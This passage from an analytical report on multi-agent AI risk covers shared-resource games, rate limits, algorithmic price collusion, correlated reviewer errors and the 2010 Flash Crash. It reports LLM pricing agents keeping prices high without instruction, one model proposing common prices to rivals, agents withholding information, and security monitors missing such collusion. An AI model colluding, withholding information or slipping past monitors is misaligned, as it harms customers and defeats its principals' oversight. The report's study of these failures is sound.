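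This would modestly extend the existing guidance. OWASP already recommends that both parties to a conversation authenticate each other and check that messages make sense. A team that has set this up could add a rule that two agents must confirm they hold the same version of a record before either files it. Some of the successful agents in the experiments did this unprompted, reading the terms back to the other side line by line.

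The Careful Adoption guidance comes closer still to covering joint testing, because it asks evaluators to test how the presence of other agents affects performance. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey of 40 benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) take it as a premise, without measuring it, that nobody can predict the dangers of interaction from tests of single agents. The mixed pairs in *The Collaboration Tax* offer some support for this. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 on average, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. One of each scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model took which role. A company that tested its GPT-5 agents only on each other would therefore overestimate how well they would work with a customer's weaker agent.

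An organisation can test its own agents together if it has the time and money. Testing agents from two organisations also requires both to let their agents interact before they do business. In cases of miscoordination, however, all parties want the same result, so each has a reason to take part in the test and none has a reason to cheat.

### A commons with ten agents

Conflict is harder to deal with because the parties don't all want the same result. They end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one of them could do better without making the others worse off.

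Suppose ten agents, each with a different owner, share a resource, and each can take one extra unit. The unit is worth 10 to the agent that takes it, but taking it wears down the resource, so each of the ten agents, including the taker, loses 2. An agent therefore gains 8 by taking a unit. If k agents take one, each taker ends up with 10 − 2k and each agent that abstains with −2k.

| Agents that take a unit | Result for each taker | Result for each abstainer |
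|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

An agent that switches from abstaining to taking improves its own result by 8, whatever the others do. With nine takers, for example, the last abstainer can move from −18 to −10. So all ten take the unit and each loses 10, which is far from the frontier because each could have had 0 if all had abstained.

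This definition of conflict is stricter than everyday use. If a single agent takes a unit, it gains 8 and the other nine lose 18 between them. Most people would call this a bad outcome, but it is on the frontier because going back to zero would hurt the taker. It counts as conflict only if the agents can pay each other. Each of the nine could then give the taker 1 to abstain, leaving the taker with 9 and the others with a loss of 1 each instead of 2. Without payments, the outcome is off the frontier only when at least five agents take a unit.

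A security team investigating this would find ten authorised agents and ten ordinary transactions. Least privilege could in principle solve the problem, since each owner can forbid its agent to take the extra unit, but an owner that does so while the others keep taking it loses 18 instead of 10. If one company owned all ten agents, it would bear the whole loss of 100 and could end it by changing a single setting. Ten separate owners would need an agreement and a way to enforce it, such as a monitor covering all the agents.

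### How language models behave in a commons

Real agents usually meet more than once, so they can build trust or retaliate. Piatti and colleagues created GovSim in 2024 to test whether language models would restrain themselves when they interact repeatedly. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the game, describes its rules. The agents share a pool of up to 100 units for at most twelve rounds, and each agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. The three versions of the game involve a lake with fish, a pasture, and a river that factories pollute.

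A full pool can supply 50 units a round indefinitely. If the agents take 60, the pool recovers only to 80 after the first round and to 40 after the second, and the third round empties it. In the original version, the agents could talk between rounds, yet the best of the fifteen models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs, according to Hammond and colleagues. They add that when one agent took too much, the others often took more as well.

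More recent models seem to do better when resources are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version with five agents. Each agent needed seven units per round, and any agent that could not cover this from its catch or savings dropped out permanently. The lake could supply 50 units, and the agents needed 35 in total. With no power to make rules, the agents kept the fishery going to the end in 29 of 40 runs (72.5%). In 21 of the 40 runs, the fishery lasted and no agent dropped out.

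The 72.5% is an average over eight models, some of them small, while 54% was the best result of fifteen, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. But the two percentages can't be compared directly because the games are different, and the need for seven units might make agents either greedier or more careful with the lake. More than a quarter of the groups ruined a lake that could have fed them all with fifteen units to spare.

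When the lake shrank until it could only just feed everyone over the whole game, the share of runs in which nobody starved fell to 5%. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents of equal standing kept a similar pool close to its capacity, but groups in which some agents had power over others ruined it sooner and more often. Restraint in a laboratory commons is therefore weak evidence of restraint in a market where a few large buyers deal with many small ones.

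The contract negotiations in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments test the definition of conflict more directly, and with newer models. A buyer's agents and a seller's agents each had private figures and had to agree on terms. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements, different terms would have been better for at least one side without making the other worse off. The two sides had filed matching contracts in all 73 cases, so a control that compares records would have passed them.

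### Rate limits and the total load

Hammond and colleagues list web services among the common resources that companies' agents might exhaust. The usual protection is a rate limit, which caps how many requests a client can make in a given time. Both the Careful Adoption guidance and OWASP's list recommend such limits.

A service that can handle 10,000 requests per minute might allow each agent 60. A hundred agents can send at most 6,000, which is safe. Three hundred agents can send 18,000, overloading the service even though each agent obeys its limit. The possible load first exceeds capacity at 167 agents, which can send 10,020 requests per minute.

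The service might run for months with three hundred agents, because they rarely all need it at once. If each sends 20 requests in a typical minute, the load is only 6,000. The fixed limit stops working when something makes all the agents busy together, like the closed port in the parts shortage. An owner can also get round the limit by running five agents instead of one, which raises its allowance to 300 requests a minute. The identity controls in the guidance would help prevent this, since a service that knows who is behind each agent can set a limit per owner.

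The service can cap total traffic by refusing every request above 10,000 per minute, however many agents there are, and it needs nobody's permission to do so. This cap is a security control because it protects availability. It is also a population-level control because it responds to what all the agents do together, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that security controls never work on populations.

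### Who is served, and at what loss

The cap of 10,000 requests a minute keeps the service running but doesn't determine which requests get through. When the agents send 18,000 a minute, the service has to refuse 8,000 of them, and which ones it refuses can matter a great deal to the agents' owners.

Suppose each agent has one job that takes 60 requests and is worthless unless finished within the minute. A hundred jobs are urgent and worth £100 each, and the other two hundred are routine and worth £10 each. The service has capacity for 166 complete jobs.

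| Rule for sharing the capacity | Jobs finished | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 33 requests per agent | 0 | £0 |
| First come, first served, if routine jobs arrive first | 166 | £1,660 |
| Random draw | 166 | about £6,640 on average |
| Most valuable jobs first | 166 | £10,660 |

All four rules stay within the cap, and an availability dashboard would look the same under each. If the requests are split equally, no agent gets enough to finish its job. First come, first served gives every owner a reason to build an agent that asks earlier and more often. To put the most valuable jobs first, the service would need to know what each job is worth, and any agent it asks has a reason to call its own job urgent.

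Charging for access avoids some of these problems. At £11 per job, the owners of routine jobs would drop out and all the urgent jobs would go through, although 4,000 requests per minute of capacity would go unused. Auctions can also reduce the rewards for dishonesty. In one scenario run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a sealed-bid auction that strictly awarded the item to the highest authorised bid prevented agents with deceptive instructions from winning. But a price measures what an owner can pay, and a clinic with a small budget may need the service more than a trading firm does. Choosing between the two is a matter of fairness or commercial policy, which a service's security team has no special authority to decide.

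Rehm's experiment suggests that the agents would find it difficult to settle the matter among themselves. In the harshest version of the game, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not for five. Rehm let the agents write rules as short programs, try them out and vote on them. Across all versions, about 17% of their proposals would have expelled an agent named in a preview of the rule's effects, and only 1.6% of those passed. In a controlled comparison, voters approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview listed no effects.

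A reserve made the choice easier to avoid. When Rehm gave the group a store of 100 units to distribute, the share of groups that survived the harshest version without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents remained at the end in ten of the eleven successful runs. A web service can similarly pay for spare servers. This is often sensible, but another doubling in the number of agents could use up the extra capacity.

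### Whether more capable agents will do better

Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, but warn that conflict could get worse because the agents may use their extra skill to pursue selfish incentives.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that fail because they are unreliable from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals well. Better models should be more reliable, but they won't change the payoffs in the commons, where taking the unit is worth 8 to an agent regardless of its ability.

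The evidence on miscoordination mostly supports the argument. *The Collaboration Tax* found that more capable models lost less by working in pairs. The chart behind that finding ranks the models by how much they lost, not by a separate measure of capability, so the perfect ordering is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked far better in pairs than GPT-4.1 nano did, as expected.

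In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that capability did not predict cooperation across eight models. They told agents to maximise the whole group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

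The two results are compatible if communication takes both skill and a disposition to use it. Better reasoning helps two models that are already trying to solve a puzzle together, but it won't make a model share what it knows if it isn't disposed to. The agents that never opened their directory of colleagues ran on some of the strongest models of 2026. Greater capability probably reduces miscoordination, but more slowly than Hammond and colleagues' argument suggests.

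Their prediction about conflict has less direct evidence. They acknowledge that capable agents could also help resolve disputes by finding compromises that people overlook or by monitoring whether the parties keep to an agreement. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, allowing the models to reason at length before they proposed rules and voted raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, the same effect on survival as the store of 100 units. This may not be progress on conflict, because all eleven successful groups survived by expelling members, and Rehm's measure of success counts agents that starve but not agents that are expelled.

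## Collusion and correlated errors among agents meant to be independent

Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, but in other settings people rely on agents to act independently. Customers get a fair price only if each seller decides for itself whether to undercut the others, and a second reviewer is useful only if it can notice what the first one missed.

Agents can lose this independence by colluding, where each holds back from competing because it expects to lose more than it would gain. They can also make correlated errors because of something they share, even if they don't react to each other.

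### How two sellers can keep prices high without a message

A simulated market used by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, shows how this works. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can buy from either or from neither. If each seller picks the best price it can, given the other's price, both end up charging 1.47. A single company that owned both would charge 1.92 for each product. The market's demand formula gives these profits per round:

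| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92. Seller A can earn about 7 more in the next round by cutting its price to 1.66, its most profitable reply. Seller B then loses a large part of its sales and cuts its own price. If both drop to 1.47, A earns about 11 less per round than it did at 1.92, so a single round of low prices more than wipes out its gain. Once A has learned this, it leaves its price alone, and B does the same for the same reason, even though they have exchanged nothing except their public prices.

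How well this works depends on how much the sellers value future profit. If a price cut leads to low prices forever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as a seller values profit in the next round at 39% or more of the same profit now, since (41.0 − 33.8) / (41.0 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39. If the low prices last only one round, the threshold rises to about 63%. Most businesses value profit tomorrow at far more than 63% of the same profit today.

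Calvano and colleagues tested whether software would learn to collude without help. They used Q-learning, an older kind of AI in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, and added uncertainty.

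The main objection was that a sensible business might never use Q-learning programs to set prices, because they need a long and costly training period and a competitor can easily exploit them.

### Margins at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes came around the time the software arrived.

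Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because headquarters are less likely than local managers to be reacting to conditions at one station.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted it and rose by 28% if both did.

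These differences help rule out simpler explanations. If the software only found better prices or cut costs, stations without competitors should have benefited too, and so should a station that adopted it alone. The pattern fits software that learned not to undercut rivals. But the researchers inferred adoption from the prices themselves and could not see how the programs made decisions. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm.

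### Language models that set prices

Language models remove most of the practical objection because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds at a time. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could write notes to itself for the next round. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and neither was told that its competitor was a machine.

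The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents given the first set earned close to monopoly profits, while agents given the second charged about 1.69 on average towards the end. A business owner could easily write either version without realising that the choice affects how hard the agent competes.

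To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked for concerns about price wars in the agents' notes. They rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Concerns about price wars in the notes therefore contribute to the high prices, but an effect of this size leaves much of the difference unexplained.

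The punishment was also mild. When a competitor cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first set of instructions cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round, on average. At that rate, a seller in the table above could cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and keep most of its gain. The average may hide stronger reactions to large cuts, but in runs that paired the two sets of instructions, the agent that charged less earned more. The language models may have avoided undercutting partly because they predicted a price war that would not have come, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs had learned about punishment from experience.

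In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first set of instructions, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons much better. The agents still did not compete fully. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were a little over 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

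Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to make and divided the market between themselves.

### Conditions that break the collusion

Most of these experiments used two nearly identical agents, which favours collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agents differ or there are more of them. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

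| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

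Collusion between language models looks much less likely in a market with many different sellers than in the original experiments, but it persists in some important cases. Three sellers took longer to settle than two but ended up with even higher prices. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Agents that had not settled on high prices by the end of an experiment might still do so in a market that runs for years.

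These results are compatible with those of Fish and colleagues, who found that prices stayed high despite differences in instructions and product quality. Keppo and colleagues varied patience, access to data and the type of algorithm, which more strongly affect whether an agent can recognise and punish a price cut. They also found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A principal who wants its agent to compete can therefore give it such instructions, but a principal who profits from high prices has little reason to do so.

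### What security controls would find, and what competition law examines

If both firms in Fish and colleagues' experiment had followed the Careful Adoption guidance closely, their agents would have passed the identity checks, as would the factories' purchasing agents. The firms' agents sent each other no messages to encrypt or log, and a log of their prices would have shown only decisions that each agent had the authority to make. If a firm set its baseline for unusual behaviour after prices had risen, it would get an alert only when the agents started to compete.

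Logs of the agents' reasoning would have helped a little. The notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 221, or about one in 400, seemed to express a wish to avoid a price war. A human manager might write the same thing in a lawful memo.

Message logs do reveal collusion when agents collude openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted to itself that its "pricing coordination worked". Anyone who read that log would have found the collusion. But an organisation would still need to look for it, and security teams normally look for actions that harm their own employer.

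Other security controls could in principle reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that prices fall when one seller knows less about its competitor's past prices, so keeping price data confidential can protect customers. This is difficult in a shop or at a petrol station, where prices have to be visible. Least privilege could include a maximum price, and many commercial pricing tools already let firms set one. But a cap would have to be close to the competitive price to stop collusion, and a firm usually doesn't know that price and has no incentive to charge it.

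The main rules against price fixing in the United States and the European Union concern agreements or coordination between firms, and competitors who independently watch and match each other's prices have generally not broken them. Pricing agents complicate this distinction because they can produce the effect of a cartel without any agreement. An owner may not even know what strategy its agent has learned.

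Authorities can instead examine the conditions that make coordination possible. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing as a way for firms to coordinate. They suggest that merger reviews should also consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more similar. Investigators can compare prices and margins across a whole market, as the petrol study did, a comparison that no single firm's security team could make.

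They can also ask what a firm knew about its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. Asking the model is not enough, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

### Approval by three agents

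The Careful Adoption guidance relies on independence among agents as a safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human reviewer approve high-stakes actions as well. They also recommend "redundant agents that validate each other's outputs", and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. These recommendations do not require the agents to run on different models.

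Suppose three agents must all approve each payment, and each one misses 10% of faulty payments. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faulty payments.

Now suppose that half of each agent's misses come from a shared cause, such as a type of forged invoice that their common model fails to detect. That cause makes all three agents miss the same 5% of faulty payments. Each agent still independently misses about 5.3% of the other 95%, which adds only 0.01 percentage points to the joint miss rate. About 5% of faulty payments now get past all three agents, fifty times as many as in the first calculation.

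| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The second reviewer halves the risk, so the control helps even when errors are correlated. Further reviewers add almost no protection, but an organisation that saw three approvals on every payment could easily believe it was much safer than with two.

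The effect of correlation also depends on the approval rule. If two votes out of three are enough to approve a payment, independent reviewers let through 2.8% of faulty payments and correlated reviewers let through 5.8%. Correlation weakens the strictest rule most, because unanimous approval gets nearly all its extra strength from independence.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The assumption that half the misses are shared is only an illustration, but several measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong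 answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that other good models also make. An organisation that upgrades all its reviewers could therefore reduce its error rate by less than expected from their individual scores.

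Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Agents that validate each other's outputs may accept shared errors in much the same way.

Flawed test questions may account for some of the agreement among models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000 that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Some of these questions were flawed, so the models may have agreed on a reasonable answer that the marking scheme rejected.

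A question can also have one wrong answer that models are much more likely to give than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers coincide, and treats a pair's agreement as notable only if it exceeds that level. This is a sensible way to find out whether two models have something particular in common. But an organisation deciding how far to trust its panel of reviewers should count errors that every model is prone to in full, because they are the most dangerous kind.

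The figures from Kim and colleagues also can't be applied directly to the payment example. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If reviewers can only say yes or no, any two that wrongly approve a faulty payment have given the same answer, so the important number is how often they are wrong at the same time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15% if their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation were 0.2.

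This correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 60% chance, their errors are identical whatever happens, even though none of them reasoned badly. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The comparison still supports the view that different commercial models are poor substitutes for independent opinions, but the gap between models and people may be smaller than it appears.

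### When many principals use similar agents

Correlated errors can also affect people who never chose any of the agents. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead picked one of the available language models at random, about 20% got no interview.

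A firm that checked its own agent would find nothing unusual, because the agent's task was to reject three quarters of applicants. Nobody in the simulation colluded, but an applicant whom one model had underrated gained much less from nineteen further applications than one might expect.

Shopping agents can share a bias in the same way. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, AI agents bought from and sold to each other. All the models tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a better offer.

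A single customer whose agent buys hastily gets a somewhat worse deal. If most customers' agents buy hastily, sellers have a reason to invest in speed and let quality decline, which also harms customers whose agents compare offers carefully. Having a second agent approve each purchase would help only if that agent looked for alternatives. If it just checked that the proposal met the customer's requirements, it would approve many of the same purchases.

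### How much independence different models and human reviewers restore

The evidence partly supports having organisations use different models. In the simulated job market, if all twenty firms had used one model and the same job description, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%. Choosing models at random reduced the share excluded by every firm to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions were independent.

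The benefit depends on which models an organisation chooses. On the leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer raised it by only 2 points. Buying from a second supplier may therefore reduce identical errors less than it seems to, particularly if both suppliers' models are highly accurate.

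If using different models in the payment example reduced the shared part of each reviewer's misses from a half to a fifth, about 2% of faulty payments would get past all three reviewers, instead of 5%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 2% is still twenty times the rate for independent reviewers.

Variety can also weaken collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices near the competitive level. But while a company can choose varied reviewers for its own payments, it cannot choose its competitors' pricing software. It also may not want that variety, which would probably lower its profits.

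A human reviewer's errors should be more independent of the agents' errors than another model's would be, because people learn from different sources and notice different things. If a person also misses 10% of faulty payments, but for reasons unrelated to the agents' misses, adding that person to the three correlated agents reduces the faults that get through from 5% to 0.5%. Adding more agents with the same shared weakness could not do this, no matter how many were added. The agencies' advice to combine agents with a human for high-stakes actions is therefore much stronger than their advice for moderate stakes.

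This assumes that the person examines each payment. A reviewer who sees three approvals may reasonably conclude that a fourth check is unnecessary, and Nguyen and colleagues' warning about approval fatigue also applies. If the person examines half of the payments properly and approves the rest without looking, about 2.8% of the faults get through.

An organisation can measure how independent its reviewers are by planting faulty payments in the queue and counting how many get past all of them. With 200 planted faults and three reviewers that each miss 10%, probably none would get past all three if the reviewers were independent, while about ten would get past the correlated reviewers. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, including kinds that the reviewers' models have not seen before, or the test may miss a weakness the reviewers share.

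## Feedback loops between agents that react to each other

In a feedback loop, each agent reacts to a signal that the other agents' reactions have just changed. The loop can turn a small disturbance into a large one even if every reaction is modest and sensible. This differs from a shared weakness, which can lead agents to make the same mistake without ever affecting one another.

### Why sixty agents can fail where forty are safe

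Suppose several factories' purchasing agents watch one supplier's delivery time. When deliveries slow down, each agent orders a little early to be safe, and the early orders slow down the next day's deliveries. Each agent's early orders add 2% of today's delay to tomorrow's, so if deliveries run 100 minutes late today, each agent adds 2 minutes to tomorrow's delay.

The gain of a feedback loop is the size of the disturbance in one round divided by its size in the previous round. Here a round is one day, and the gain is 0.02 times the number of agents. After n days, the original delay of 100 minutes becomes 100 × gainⁿ minutes.

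| Agents | Gain | Delay after 1 day | After 5 days | After 10 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 80 min | 33 min | 11 min | 1 min |
| 50 | 1.0 | 100 min | 100 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| 60 | 1.2 | 120 min | 249 min | 619 min | 3,834 min |

After 20 days, the delay shrinks to about 1% of its original size with 40 agents, but with 60 it grows about 38-fold, to more than two and a half days.

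The agents are the same in both cases. A tester who showed one agent a delay of 100 minutes would see it add 2 minutes, and could reasonably conclude that it was safe. The tester would learn the 2% figure, but would also need to know how many such agents will watch the same supplier, and one factory usually can't find out how many the others use.

A gain below 1 can still produce a large total delay. Summed over all days, the delay is 100 / (1 − gain) minutes, which is 500 with 40 agents, 1,000 with 45 and 5,000 with 49. Recovery also slows, with the daily delay taking about three days to halve with 40 agents and about 34 days with 49.

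Real agents react in different directions. Some might order less when deliveries are slow, which reduces the gain. If 55 agents order early and 15 hold back by the same amount, the gain is 0.8. If those 15 then stop trading, the gain rises to 1.1, even though fewer agents remain. If too many agents hold back, the system can swing between delay and slack by growing amounts. Sixty agents that each offset 2% of a delay would turn 100 minutes of delay into 120 minutes of slack, then 144 minutes of delay.

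Two agents are enough to create a runaway loop if they react strongly to each other. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by roughly 1.27, so they rose more than tenfold in ten rounds. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have set one price and kept it.

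### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A much larger example occurred in financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share market regulators. An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the sequence of events.

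At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken the company more than five hours.

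High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 of them. Their heavy trading also raised volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the origin of the crash.

Under the 9% rule, such a loop would run away once each contract the program sells changes hands more than about eleven times within a minute. At ten trades per contract, each contract sold adds ten to the volume, and the program sells another 0.9 contracts in response. At twelve, it sells another 1.08, so the gain is above 1. Contracts circulated quickly at the worst moment. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

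By then, unfilled buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The selling program continued until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the pause, so more than half of the sale took place while prices were recovering. An explanation of the crash therefore has to consider who was willing to buy as well as how much the program sold.

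### How sensible pauses caused a second crisis

The pause in the E-Mini did not protect individual shares. At about 2:45 p.m., prices had moved far enough to trigger automatic pauses in the trading programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. Staff then had to decide whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm could lose and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with less favourable prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

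Sellers then found almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, later cancelled these trades.

Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, and one pause alone would have made little difference. Together, the pauses removed the participants that usually dampen price movements, like the 15 agents that held back in the delivery example.

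Standard security advice, including from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, is for agents to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. This protects the organisation that owns the agent. But if the agents that steady a market or a shared service all stop at the same signal, the remaining agents become less stable just when that steadying is most needed.

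### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They analysed E-Mini transactions from more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They classed 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often the accounts traded and how little they held.

Over periods of a few seconds, these accounts tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and this pattern held during the crash. The slower firms that the researchers classed as market makers usually did the opposite, but their behaviour changed during the crash. The researchers caution that these patterns do not establish a cause, because prices and holdings affect each other.

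The most troubling result for someone designing a monitor is that the fast traders responded to prices the same way on 6 May as on 3–5 May. A monitor trained on those earlier days would have detected nothing unusual. The fast traders' share of trading volume even fell, from 34% to 29%. The difference on 6 May was that the market had to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, while the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000.

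In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The paper and the official report don't independently confirm each other, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same analysis. All four researchers had also worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors.

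Others disagreed about the role of the large sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants did not believe the sale had caused the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders designed to trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were designed to do so. In a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, they offer suggestive evidence that trading between related markets broke down, so that a large seller in one market had to rely on buyers in that market. US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them.

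How to classify the crash depends partly on which explanation is right. If the selling program's missing price limit was a defect, and fixing it would have prevented the crash, then the crash was a cascade from one fault and not strictly an emergent failure. If spoofing was decisive, the crash was an attack. But the program did what its owner had chosen, and its sales of index futures cannot by themselves explain why some shares traded for a penny. The size of the crash depended on how the other participants reacted.

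### Trading halts and who operates them

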